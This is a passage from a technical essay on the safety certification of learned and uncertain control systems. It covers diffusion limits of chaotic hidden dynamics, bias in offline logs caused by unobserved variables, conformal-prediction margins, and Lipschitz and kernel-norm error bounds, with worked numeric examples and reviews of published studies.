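Melbourne and Stuart (2011), in *A Note on Diffusion Limits of Chaotic Skew Product Flows*, prove a precise version for differential equations. Let x be the visible state, y the hidden one, and ε a small number that sets how much faster y moves:

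dx/dt = f₀(y)/ε + f(x, y)
dy/dt = g(y)/ε².

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The hidden state stays in a bounded region, and its long-run behavior follows a fixed probability distribution, from which its starting value comes.
- The push f₀ averages to zero over that distribution.
- The accumulated push, suitably scaled, approaches Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movements over separate time intervals are independent and Gaussian.
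- The equation for y doesn't contain x, so the visible state can't steer the hidden one.

As ε shrinks to zero, the distribution of the path x(t) over any finite horizon then approaches that of

dX = F(X)dt + √Σ dW,

where W is Brownian motion and F(x) is the average of f(x, y) over the hidden state. If the correlations die out fast enough and x has one dimension, the diffusion coefficient is

Σ = 2∫₀^∞ E[f₀(y(0)) f₀(y(t))] dt,

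with y running at its own speed (ε = 1). This integral of the autocorrelation replaces the variance that an engineer would estimate from single residuals.

Earlier theorems required proof that the influence of the hidden system's starting state fades quickly, which is hard to establish even for well-studied systems. Melbourne and Stuart avoid this requirement, and their result covers the Lorenz equations, a classic chaotic model with three variables, but not all deterministic motion. *Deterministic homogenization for fast-slow systems with chaotic noise* (Kelly and Melbourne, 2014) extends the theory to pushes that depend on the visible state in a general way, and explicitly excludes a hidden system that repeats one cycle.

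When a load swings steadily, its pulls cancel over each full swing. They would therefore barely affect a control loop much slower than the swing, and the noise level in the limit would be zero. In a much faster loop, the pulls act as a slowly changing offset. Making the load faster or slower therefore doesn't turn a regular swing into noise.

For control in discrete steps, Gottwald and Melbourne (2013), in *Homogenization for Deterministic Maps and Multiplicative Noise*, prove a similar theorem for

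x(n+1) = x(n) + εh(x(n))f₀(y(n)) + ε²f(x(n), y(n)).

The factor h lets the size of the push depend on the visible state. The diffusion coefficient is now a sum,

σ² = E[f₀(y(0))²] + 2 Σ E[f₀(y(0))f₀(y(n))], with n running from 1 to infinity.

In their numerical example, the one-step variance is 0.319, but σ² is only 0.085 because successive pushes tend to cancel. Noise with the one-step variance would be almost four times too strong. In the doubling example it was three times too weak, so one-step residuals don't show whether that noise is too strong or too weak.

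### A shift in the average

When the size of the push depends on the state, hidden correlations also change the average motion. One push moves x, which changes h(x), and the next push is correlated with the first. To leading order, the average of the second push after the first is

ε²h(x)h′(x)E[f₀(y(0))f₀(y(1))],

where h′ is the slope of h. Adding the same effect over all later steps gives a drift correction of

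½h(x)h′(x)(σ² − E[f₀²])

in the limiting equation, when W enters as fresh noise at each instant (the Itô convention). The correction vanishes for independent pushes, for which σ² equals the one-step variance. In continuous time, it is ½σ²h(x)h′(x).

The correction can be large. In Gottwald and Melbourne's example, where h is the square root of x, the limiting equation has a long-run average of 0.38, while an equation that assumed independent pushes would give 0.75. They compared the limiting equation with direct simulations at ε = 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, using 5 million runs, and the results confirmed the predicted correction.

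A correction of this kind can also invalidate a safety certificate. Suppose the plant's next state is 0.95x plus x times a hidden gain error. The gain error has mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, and it follows the doubling rule, so its correlations halve at each step. If the gain errors were independent, the plant would get the same certificate as the state-dependent noise in the first section, 96 percent over any horizon. With the real correlations, the average of x shrinks by about 1 percent per step instead of 5, and the average of x² grows. The drift condition fails even though the engineer has the right mean and variance at every state.

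### When the machine steers the hidden variable

The assumption that x doesn't affect y rarely holds for a machine under control. A drone swings its load by accelerating. If it accelerates back and forth by 0.5 m/s² in time with the swing of a load on a 1-meter cable, the swing grows by about 4.6 degrees per second and reaches about 37 degrees after four swings. A controller that reacts to the load's pull can produce this rhythm by itself. Noise drawn independently of the commands can't represent this growing swing, for the same reason it can't represent a wrong gain.

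Engel, Gkogkas and Kuehn (2020), in *Homogenization of Coupled Fast-Slow Systems via Intermediate Stochastic Regularization*, call the one-way structure "a big practical restriction" because fast and slow variables affect each other in most applications. They study equations where g depends on both x and y. Their limiting equation has an additional drift term that accounts for the visible state's effect on the hidden state's path.

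Engel and colleagues' result is weaker than the one for hidden variables that x can't steer. It gives the averages of functions of x at fixed times but doesn't show that the distribution of whole paths converges. A safety certificate needs whole paths, because a run that leaves the safe set and returns before the end still counts as a failure. The strongly coupled version also requires the hidden system to lose its memory faster than disturbances within it grow, and they leave open how many systems satisfy this condition. The requirements are milder when x affects the hidden motion only weakly.

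### Rare failures

Even when every assumption of a limit theorem holds, the theorem describes typical runs better than rare ones. Safety certificates concern the rare ones.

In the doubling example with c = 0.049, if x starts at 0, the residual can never push it beyond 20 × 0.049 = 0.98, so the plant never fails. Gaussian noise of matching strength eventually drives x past 1. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (Deser, Römer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast for systems with two stable states, where bounded chaotic forcing may never push the system between them.

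When the forcing is strong enough, the average waiting time before an escape grows like exp(V/(2δ)), where δ is the strength of the forcing and V measures how hard the easiest route out is. The derivation of this law requires ε to be much smaller than δ. Lowering δ makes escapes rarer, so the hidden motion must be faster for the law to apply. Deser and colleagues found that the law held far outside this limit in a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of ocean currents that warms Europe. Treating hidden motion as noise can therefore work in cases the derivation doesn't cover, at least in that model.

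Bouchet, Grafke and colleagues (2015), in *Large Deviations in Fast-Slow Systems*, find a more general obstacle when the hidden variable is fast and has some noise of its own. Typical departures of the visible state from its average path have size √α, where α is the ratio of the fast time scale to the slow one, and the central limit theorem describes them well. Large departures have probabilities of roughly exp(−I/α), and the exponent I generally differs from that of any equation with Gaussian noise for the visible state alone. Overestimating the exponent by 20 percent makes a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 appear as 1 in a million.

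The hidden variable can also make large departures more likely than Gaussian noise would. Gottwald and Melbourne discuss maps in which y moves very slowly near zero, at a rate set by a parameter γ, so it stays there for many steps and pushes x the same way throughout. If γ is above ½, such episodes are so common that the limit is a process with sudden jumps instead of Brownian motion. If γ is 0.4, the Brownian limit holds, but the chance that y is about to spend n steps near zero falls only as 1/n^1.5, so an episode twice as long is only 2.8 times rarer. A certificate based on the Gaussian limit would badly underestimate the risk of a long push.

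The known convergence rates are too slow to fill this gap. Antoniou and Melbourne (2018) obtained the first ones in *Rate of Convergence in the Weak Invariance Principle for Deterministic Systems*. For strongly chaotic hidden maps, the distance between the true distribution of paths and the limiting one is at most about a constant times ε^(1/3). If that distance is 0.01, the failure probabilities under the two distributions can differ by a percentage point, even after the engineer enlarges the unsafe set by 0.01.

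If the constant were 1, guaranteeing this distance would require ε = 10⁻⁶, or 10¹² hidden steps per unit of slow time. A hidden variable that changed a billion times a second would take about 17 minutes to complete that many steps. Antoniou and Melbourne say their rates are certainly not optimal, so real systems may be much closer to the limit than the theorem guarantees. *Wasserstein convergence rates in the invariance principle for deterministic dynamical systems* (2022) uses another measure of distance and obtains an even slower rate of about ε^(1/4).

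## Error statistics that change with the controller

A description of the residual that is correct in one closed loop can be wrong in another. Safety proofs often depend on the description carrying over, because the logged data come from an older controller or a human operator, while the certificate is for a new controller that has never run.

Error statistics estimated from the log can be wrong for the new controller because it visits states that the old one rarely reached. They can also be wrong at states the log covers well, if the old operator reacted to something that the log doesn't record.

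### New states

The first log in the gain-error example had this gap because it stopped at 0.3, and the residuals beyond that were larger. A car whose model omits air drag has the same problem if all the data come from driving at about 10 m/s and the new controller drives at 20 m/s, where the drag is four times as large.

At any given speed, the drag is the same under both controllers. An engineer who fits the residual as a function of speed therefore has a correct model up to the highest speed in the log, and can see where the data stop. Driving at 20 m/s would supply the missing data.

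### An operator who can see the ice

Filling the gap is harder when the operator can observe something that isn't in the log. Suppose a road is icy half the time, and the log records speed and skids but not ice. At high speed, the risk of a skid in one step is 0.01 on a dry road and 0.5 on ice. The driver can see whether the road is icy, and goes fast with probability 0.9 when it is dry and 0.1 when it is icy.

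Of the fast steps in the log, 90 percent took place on a dry road. The log therefore shows a skid rate at high speed of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

A new controller that always drives fast and has no ice sensor meets ice half the time. Its skid rate is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.255,

more than four times as high. Both figures describe the same recorded state and the same action. A longer log would only confirm 0.059, which is the correct rate for this driver.

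If the road condition is redrawn independently at each step, the probability of ten fast steps without a skid is 0.745¹⁰ = 0.05, but the estimate from the log is 0.941¹⁰ = 0.54.

If the ice lasts for the whole run instead, the log is misleading in another way. The driver almost never goes fast for ten steps in a row on ice, so nearly all the ten-step fast stretches in the log are on dry road, and 90 percent of them have no skid. The new controller starts half its runs on ice, where it almost always skids within ten steps, so it completes only 45 percent of its runs without a skid.

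The drift condition depends on the average next value of the barrier function when the new controller chooses an action. The log gives that average only for steps in which the driver chose the same action, and the driver's choice was evidence about the ice.

### Offline and online probabilities

Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, give the general formulas. Let x be the visible state, u the action, w the hidden variable and x′ the next visible state. The operator, who can see w, chooses u with probability π(u|x,w). The transition probabilities in the log are then

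P_offline(x′|x,u) = Σ P(w|x) π(u|x,w) P(x′|x,u,w) / Σ P(w|x) π(u|x,w),

where both sums run over w. A controller that can't see w faces

P_online(x′|x,u) = Σ P(w|x) P(x′|x,u,w).

For fast driving on the half-icy road, the offline formula gives 0.0295/0.5 = 0.059, and the online formula gives 0.255. The two formulas differ only in the factor π(u|x,w), which weights each hidden condition by how often the operator took the action in it. If the operator ignores w, this factor cancels and the formulas agree. A driver who chose the speed by tossing a coin would have logged the correct rate of 0.255, but would also have skidded many more times.

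The bias can make a dangerous action look completely safe. In an example by Jing and Nakahira, an action keeps the system safe with probability 1 under one hidden condition and 0.1 under another. The operator never takes the action under the second condition, so the log shows a perfect safety record. If the two conditions are equally likely, the true probability that the action keeps the system safe for one step is 0.55.

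### A certificate for the online probabilities

Jing and Nakahira propose a certificate based on a quantity Q(x,u,t). It is the probability that the system stays safe until the end of an episode if it takes action u at time t and follows a fixed reference policy afterwards. The controller may take an action only if

Q(x,u,t) ≥ average of Q(x,U,t),

where U is an action drawn from the reference policy. The right-hand side is the reference policy's own probability of staying safe from that point, V(x,t). The rule therefore permits any action that is at least as safe as the reference policy's average choice. Such an action always exists, because the safest available action can't be worse than an average.

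Under this rule, the expected next value of V is never below its present value, so 1 − V is a barrier function with β = 0. If V is at least 1 − ε at the start, the probability of becoming unsafe during the episode is at most ε, by the argument from the first section.

The proof needs no noise model, but Q has to describe the online probabilities, and the engineer has only the offline log. Jing and Nakahira suggest taking Q from causal reinforcement learning, which corrects for hidden variables under stated assumptions. Their example, the front-door adjustment, requires the log to contain an intermediate variable through which the action has all of its effect.

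The adjustment can recover the true skid rate on the half-icy road. Suppose the log records the speed the driver commanded and the actual speed, and the two sometimes differ for reasons unrelated to ice. When the driver commanded high speed and the car went fast, the skid rate is 0.059. When the driver commanded low speed but the car went fast, the road was icy 90 percent of the time, and the skid rate is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.451. The driver gives each command half the time, so the adjustment weights the two rates equally, which gives 0.255.

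This works only if the command affects skidding solely through the actual speed. If ice also made the car more likely to deviate from the command, the answer would be wrong. The engineer can't confirm this from the log and has to know it from the car's design.

Jing and Nakahira also assume that the hidden variable at each step depends only on the present visible state. This assumption fails for ice that lasts many steps and for the swinging load of the previous section.

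The certificate was tested in a simulation of a car on a road where the speed limit alternates between 3 and 5. A hidden slipperiness variable, ranging from 0 to 3, weakens both acceleration and braking. The logged data come from a simulated human driver who sees the slipperiness and brakes harder when it is high. The target was at least an 80 percent probability of staying within the speed limit over ten steps.

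In 100 batches of 100 runs, the controller with the certificate met the target. A controller that used the quadruped study's barrier condition, evaluated with the log's statistics, missed it.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the second controller's failure came from the biased log. Jing and Nakahira gave their own method an unbiased Q instead of making it learn one from the log. The second controller used a score h between −1 and 1, negative in unsafe states, and had to keep the expected next score above 0.01h − 0.5. Even from the safest state, this allows an expected next score of −0.49, so the condition would have permitted unsafe actions even with the correct statistics. Running the same controller with the online probabilities would have separated the effect of the biased log from that of the loose condition.

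### Margins from ranked errors

Conformal prediction avoids choosing a noise distribution. The engineer records n calibration runs and gives each one a score, such as the largest prediction error in the run. To cover a new run with probability at least 1 − δ, the margin is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

If k is larger than n, the margin is infinite. A 95 percent guarantee therefore needs at least 19 scores.

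The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the joint distribution of the scores. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. The scores may have any distribution, and the errors that produce them may be biased or deterministic.

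The stated probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so the probability for a particular set can be lower. With 41 independent runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is the 40th smallest score. It covers 95.2 percent of new runs on average, but there is a 7 percent chance that the margin from a given calibration set covers fewer than 90 percent.

In the gain-error example, this method avoids the false certificate that the noise model gave. Suppose the calibration runs last 100 steps, have starting points spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, and continue even if x passes the limit. The largest residual in a run is 0.07 × 1.02⁹⁹, or 0.497, times the size of the starting point. The 95 percent margin is therefore about 0.094. A proof that allows errors of up to this size at every step can only bound x by about 20 × 0.094 = 1.9, so the engineer can't certify the machine.

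With calibration runs of only 20 steps, the margin would be about 0.019, and the same proof would appear to show that |x| stays below 0.39 forever. That bound is valid for new 20-step runs with 95 percent probability, but a run starting from 0.2 still fails at step 82. The calibration runs must last as long as the run the certificate covers.

### One step or a whole run

Some methods score single steps instead of whole runs. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) control simulated robots from camera images, using a learned model that predicts a compressed description of the next image. They score each prediction error relative to a learned covariance. They allow each step a failure probability of δ/T, which adds up to δ over a horizon of T steps.

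For 100 steps and δ = 0.05, each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 calibration scores. Adding the probabilities is valid even if the errors in the new run depend on one another. But each new score must be exchangeable with the calibration scores, which may not hold if many calibration scores came from the same run.

Suppose each run has its own constant offset, and the engineer takes 2,000 one-step scores from four runs of 500 steps. The rule then picks the largest score, but the data contain only four different offsets. A new run has a larger offset than all four with probability 1/5, so the margin is too small at every step in 20 percent of new runs, compared with the guaranteed maximum of 5 percent.

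Whole-run scores avoid this problem because each run counts once. The errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, so the method allows constant offsets, errors from swinging loads, and errors that are a fixed function of the state. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) calibrates a tube around the entire sequence of prediction errors. A run with extreme errors at many steps counts as only one of the runs that the design may leave outside the tube.

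If the margin is the largest score in N independent runs, the chance that more than a fraction ε of new runs exceed it is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Ninety runs therefore give 99 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of new runs leave the tube.

A controller that replans at every step uses a new prediction window each time, and Calafiore adds up the risks of these windows. Keeping the total risk for 100 updates at 5 percent requires ε = 0.0005 for each window, which takes about 9,200 calibration runs at the same confidence.

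A margin based on the worst moment of a run can also be too wide to use at quieter moments. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (Taghieh and Park, 2026) addresses this for a simulated power grid with three generators. A neural network predicts the likely size of the error from the latest measurements. The score of a run is its largest ratio of actual to predicted error, and the margin at each moment is the calibrated ratio times the network's prediction. Poor predictions widen the margin but don't invalidate the guarantee.

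The controller had to keep every generator's frequency within 0.5 Hz of a reference value. With the learned margin, which had a median size of 0.45 Hz, it could certify the next measurement as safe at 47 percent of the instants. With a constant margin calibrated in the same way, which was 1.42 Hz, it could never do so.

### How the margin changes the errors

A controller that uses the margin behaves differently from the one that produced the calibration runs. It may brake earlier, turn more sharply or keep farther from an obstacle, which takes the system to different states and changes the model's prediction errors. The calibration runs and the new run are no longer exchangeable.

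Suppose that a wider margin makes a controller act more forcefully, and that the largest error in every run is 0.1 plus half the margin. Calibrating on runs without a margin gives a margin of 0.1. With that margin in place, the error rises to 0.15, so the margin covers none of the runs, although the target was 95 percent. Recalibrating raises the margin to 0.15, but the error then rises to 0.175. The margin approaches 0.2 with further rounds but is too small after each one. If the error were 0.1 plus 1.2 times the margin, no margin would be large enough.

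The effect can also be harmless. A margin that keeps a car at lower speeds, for example, reduces the error from unmodeled drag.

Calafiore identifies a class of systems in which the margin has no effect on the errors. The plant is linear, the model is exact except for an additive disturbance, and the feedback gain is fixed. Write the state as x = z + e, where z is the planned state and e the deviation from it. If the plant follows 0.95x plus a planned input and a disturbance w, the deviation obeys

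e(k+1) = 0.95e(k) + w(k).

The plan z doesn't appear in this equation, so tightening the constraints changes the plan but not the deviations. An engineer can therefore run recorded disturbances through the equation to get valid calibration runs for any plan, provided that the disturbances don't depend on the controller.

This is no longer true if the model error depends on the state. With a gain error of 0.07, the deviation obeys

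e(k+1) = 1.02e(k) + 0.07z(k) + w(k),

and every change of plan changes the errors. Calafiore leaves a full theory for nonlinear plants open, because their prediction errors may depend strongly on the planned states and inputs.

### Assuming exchangeability or correcting for its failure

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) simply assumes exchangeability. It scores each run by the largest error in the learned model's predicted rate of change, and tightens the barrier condition by a margin q computed from the calibration runs' scores. The calibration runs must then be exchangeable with a run under a controller that depends on q, and therefore on the calibration runs themselves. The paper allows runs to use different controllers, which makes exchangeability harder to justify.

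In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, they calibrated a 95 percent margin for runs of 5 seconds. Starting from 30 different states, the controller with the margin kept a safe distance, and one without it did not. They don't report how often the margin covered the error, and 30 safe runs are too few to confirm a 95 percent probability.

As an alternative, Hsu and Tsukamoto mention weighted conformal prediction. The engineer gives each calibration run a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with more weight for runs that resemble the new one. The probability of coverage is then at least

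1 − δ − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + Σwⱼ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the scores before and after swapping run i with the new run. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If every dᵢ is 0.1 and there are many runs with equal weight, a 95 percent guarantee drops to about 85 percent.

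The formula shows how much coverage can be lost when exchangeability fails, but the engineer rarely knows dᵢ for a controller that hasn't run yet. Weighting also can't make up for a lack of calibration runs that resemble the new one, because small weights make the margin infinite and large weights leave a large coverage gap.

Calafiore also suggests adjusting the margin during operation when errors vary with the operating regime. Adaptive conformal methods widen the margin after each miss (an error larger than the margin) and narrow it slightly after each success. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if the error distribution keeps changing. But a target of 5 percent per step still allows about five misses in 100 steps, and even the first may cause an accident.

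### Staying near the calibration data

Nath and colleagues also assume exchangeability, but they make it more plausible by varying the starting positions and goals in the calibration runs and by requiring the planned tube to stay inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states. The ellipsoid constraint keeps the system away from states where the controller has no data and where a calibrated margin can fail to contain the true trajectory. It doesn't ensure that the system visits the states inside the ellipsoid as often as the calibration runs did.

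In 35 trials per task, an arm with a forbidden range of joint angles and two arms moving a rope around an obstacle obeyed their constraints in every trial. A gripper that had to stay below 9 centimeters did so in 94 percent of trials. With the same planner and ellipsoid but no error margins, it did so in only 31 percent.

These rates don't show whether the error sets had the stated coverage, because a robot can remain safe after an error larger than the margin, for example when it is far from any limit.

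### Measured coverage

Taghieh and Park did measure coverage. They calibrated on 41 simulated events, most of them short circuits, with the margin set to zero, and tested on 42 others with the margin in place. They acknowledge that exchangeability therefore holds only approximately for their final controller. The margin held throughout 38 of the 42 test runs, or 90 percent, against a target of 95 percent.

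They calculate that four or more misses would occur with probability 0.19 even if the assumption held exactly. The result is therefore consistent with the guarantee, but also with a considerable loss of coverage. With 38 successes in 42 runs, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 77 to 97 percent. In the four runs with misses, the error exceeded the margin only when the controller had issued no certificate.

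A different kind of event did produce false certificates. The calibration set included short circuits and permanent line outages, but no short circuit followed by a permanent outage. Taghieh and Park tested six cases with this sequence. In one of them, the controller certified four instants, and the frequency went outside the limit after each. The margin at those instants was about 0.1 Hz, and the error was between 0.12 and 0.25 Hz.

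### When more caution leads to more failures

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, found signs that a larger conformal margin can make a controller less safe. They simulated a car that has to overtake one vehicle and avoid another coming toward it. An ordinary controller drives the car, and a learned backup policy takes over when a learned safety value minus the margin falls to zero or below. The margin covers the amount by which the learned value overestimates the backup policy's safety.

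They trained five versions from different random starting weights and calibrated each with 10,000 states. With a target of 94 percent coverage, they got these results in 50 trials per version:

| Version | Margin | Trials with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2 percent |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4 percent |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 percent |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8 percent |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22 percent |

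All five versions were safer than the ordinary controller alone, which failed in 46 percent of trials, but those with larger margins failed more often. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the backup policy having to act in different states. During training and calibration, it took over only when the learned value itself reached zero, close to danger. With a large margin, it takes over much earlier, in states where it had little training.

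The table alone is weak evidence for this explanation. A large margin also means that the version had badly overestimated its own safety, so its backup policy may have been worse from the start. The second experiment avoids this problem by varying the margin within each version. Failure rates did not fall steadily as the margin grew, although with 50 trials per setting, some of this could be chance.

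Their remedy is to calibrate a second time, with the final controller. The engineer fixes the margin and every other setting, runs the controller N times from random starts, and counts the k runs that become unsafe. The uncertainty about the true probability of staying safe then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. A controller that combined all five versions failed in 2 of 50 trials. Two failures in 50 fresh runs would give 95 percent confidence that the controller stays safe in at least 88 percent of runs.

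This second step uses no residuals or noise model, and the new margin can't invalidate it because the tested controller already includes that margin. Its result holds only for that controller and the same distribution of starting states. If the engineer changes the margin after seeing the count, they have to start a new count.

It also requires running the new controller many times before anyone knows it is safe. This is easy in a simulator, but the result then depends on the simulator's model error. On the real machine, some of those runs may end in the accident the certificate was supposed to rule out. Sequential tests can continue the count during operation, but they carry the same risk.

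## Bounding the model error as an unknown function

Conformal margins require calibration runs that resemble the new run, and a controller that has never operated can't supply them. An engineer can instead assume that the residual is a fixed function of the state and changes with the state no faster than a stated rate. The proof then covers every function that fits the measurements and stays within this rate, without assigning them probabilities. If the assumption is true, the plant stays safe in every run that the certificate covers.

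### An envelope around the measurements

A residual r is Lipschitz with constant L if |r(x) − r(x′)| is at most L|x − x′| for every pair of states. Suppose the engineer has measured a residual rᵢ at each of several states xᵢ, with an error of at most σ. At any other state x, the true residual then satisfies

max over i of [rᵢ − σ − L|x − xᵢ|] ≤ r(x) ≤ min over i of [rᵢ + σ + L|x − xᵢ|].

Each measurement limits the true residual at other points to a range that widens with distance from the measurement. The residual must lie in the intersection of all these ranges, which is called a set-membership envelope.

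In the gain-error example, suppose the engineer has exact measurements at closely spaced states between −0.3 and 0.3, and takes L to be 0.1, which is above the true rate of change of 0.07. The measurement nearest to x = 0.5 is at x = 0.3, where the residual is 0.021. The residual at 0.5 can differ from this by at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so it lies between 0.001 and 0.041. The true value is 0.035. At x = 1 the range is −0.049 to 0.091, and the true value is 0.07.

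### From the envelope to a tube

To build a reachable tube, the engineer starts with the set of possible initial states, then at each step applies the nominal model to the current set and adds every residual the envelope allows there. If L is right, the tube contains the plant's state at every step, so the plant is safe as long as the tube includes no unsafe state.

When the plant starts at 0.2, the tube is almost a single point for the first 21 steps, because the measurements determine the residual. Beyond 0.3, the tube widens. At each step, its upper end moves from x to 1.05x − 0.009 and its lower end moves from x to 0.85x + 0.051. At step 60 the tube stretches from 0.34 to just over 1, so the engineer can't certify a run of 100 steps. This is correct, since the plant fails at step 82.

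The method certifies starts of up to about 0.09. The plant is actually safe for 100 steps from any start below 0.138, so the engineer has to reject some safe starts. A better calculation wouldn't certify them, because another plant that is consistent with L and all the data fails from those starts. Its residual has slope 0.07 up to 0.3 and slope 0.1 beyond that, and its exact path is the upper end of the tube.

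Measurements out to 0.6 would raise the certified limit from 0.09 to about 0.12, but more measurements below 0.3 would not change it. Under the stronger assumption that the residual is a straight line, two exact measurements would determine it everywhere, and the limit would be 0.138.

### A quadrotor with an unknown force

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues applied this idea to a quadrotor that learned to fly while avoiding the floor and ceiling. Their model has two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and a term d(x) for the acceleration due to all unmodeled vertical forces. They treat d(x) as a deterministic but unknown Lipschitz function of the state.

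The safety calculation is a game in which an imaginary opponent picks the worst disturbance within a given bound at every instant, and the controller picks the best response. The value of the game, V(x), is the smallest margin to the floor or ceiling over the whole future. While V(x) is positive, the learning algorithm may apply any control input. When V(x) reaches zero, a safe controller takes over and applies the best response.

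The bound on d(x) comes from a Gaussian process fitted to the measured residuals. At each state, the bound is the predicted value plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, a 95 percent interval. The proof uses the Gaussian process only to set this bound and never averages over the disturbance, so a persistent error can't cancel out.

The 95 percent applies to each state separately, while safety depends on many states. Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound only has to hold on one surface where V is constant, somewhere between the drone and danger. The drone can't reach danger without crossing that surface, and the safe controller can stop it there. But the surface still contains infinitely many states. For 25 of them, the probability that every interval is right would be 28 percent if the errors were independent, and higher if the errors rise and fall together.

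Fisac and colleagues could approximate this joint probability for only about 25 states at a time, so in flight they used a check that needs less computation. It calculates the probability, given all measurements so far, that the bound holds at the drone's current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over early. They acknowledge that this check gives only a local guarantee.

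In the first experiment, the learning algorithm started with the drone in mid-air and all its control parameters at zero, so the drone went into free fall. The safe controller, designed for a disturbance of at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction, applied full thrust and stopped the drone above the floor. After about a minute, the drone was roughly following its target path under the learning algorithm.

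The second experiment started with the same bound and replaced it with Gaussian process estimates during the flight. The first estimate, from 10 seconds of data, was too narrow, so the safe set was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the check kept it away from the ground until an estimate from 20 seconds of data replaced the first.

In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into the flight. With the check, the drone detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the airflow. Without it, the drone struck the ground repeatedly, even though its controller allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². Switching on the fan changed the disturbance at a given altitude and speed, which violated the proof's assumptions. The drone's success in avoiding the airflow is therefore evidence for the check, not the theorem,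 and the comparison shows only one trajectory with the check and one without.

### Kernel norms

An engineer can also restrict the residual by limiting its kernel norm, the measure of size and roughness introduced earlier. Each kernel has its own space of functions for which this norm is finite. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, assume that the norm of r is at most a known number Γ. For exact measurements, the error of the fitted function s is then at most

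|s(x) − r(x)| ≤ P(x)√(Γ² − ‖s‖²).

Here s is the function of smallest norm that passes through the data, and P(x)² is the Gaussian process variance σ²(x) from the earlier formula with the measurement noise set to zero. A noise-based proof would use P(x)² as a variance, but here it multiplies a hard limit.

The proof adds one imaginary measurement at x. The smallest-norm function through the enlarged data has squared norm

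‖s‖² + (s(x) − r(x))²/P(x)².

It can't exceed Γ², because r also passes through all these points and its norm is at most Γ. Rearranging gives the bound. If the measurements contain bounded noise, further terms widen it.

The error bound applies to any fixed function inside the kernel's space, but for common kernels, almost every function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside that space.

Γ is hard to find. The norm of s cannot exceed the norm of r, so finite data give only a lower bound. For the gain-error residual and a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, measurements at −1 and 1 give a norm of 0.106. Adding measurements at −0.5 and 0.5 raises it to 0.132. More measurements would raise it without limit, because the true norm is infinite. Every function in this kernel's space extends smoothly to the whole line, and the integral of its square is finite. The only such extension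 of 0.07x is 0.07x on the whole line, and the integral of its square is infinite. With the kernel xx′, the same residual has a norm of 0.07.

An example by Maddalena and colleagues has this problem. They learned a quadratic polynomial with a squared exponential kernel, computed the norm of a function fitted to exact data, and applied a safety factor to get Γ = 196.1. The polynomial isn't in the kernel's space for the same reason as the straight line, so no finite Γ satisfies the theorem's assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee their bounds, though the bounds may still have held in the example.

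Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers have no reliable way to derive Γ from what they usually know about a plant. They study algorithms that tune a controller by trying settings on the real machine and are meant to try only safe ones. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the proved error bound with a fixed multiple, usually 2, of the Gaussian process's standard deviation. In their simulations, the true function could fall outside such a bound, and an invalid Γ led to significant safety violations. They recommend relying instead on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise, which engineers can more often get from physics or detailed simulations.

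*Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) takes a similar shortcut in teaching a simulated drone to land faster and faster. The paper derives a worst-case error bound from Lipschitz constants and the distance to the training data, but its algorithm instead uses β times the largest predicted standard deviation along the path, with β = 1 for the drone and 0.5 for a pendulum. A Gaussian error falls within one standard deviation 68 percent of the time, and within half a standard deviation only 38 percent of the time. Both systems stayed safe in the simulations.

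Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) make some progress on estimating the norm in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. They track how the norm of s grows as the measurements become denser. If r is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the squared norm approaches its final value as a power law in the measurement spacing h. They fit the curve c − c′hᵝ to the squared norm and take √c as the estimate. A second algorithm uses the same behavior to estimate an upper bound.

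The method needs exact measurements over the whole region, taken more and more densely, and it must be safe to take them. These conditions suit approximating a controller that a computer can evaluate offline. An engineer who could safely visit every part of a machine's operating region would need the bound much less. The method also excludes the squared exponential kernel.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates an upper bound on the unknown function's norm from data, with a statistical guarantee, and notes that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard. Recent work on error bounds mostly takes the norm as given. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known upper bound on the norm, and *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) lists choosing the kernel and the correct upper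 bound among the open problems.

### Two plants with the same data

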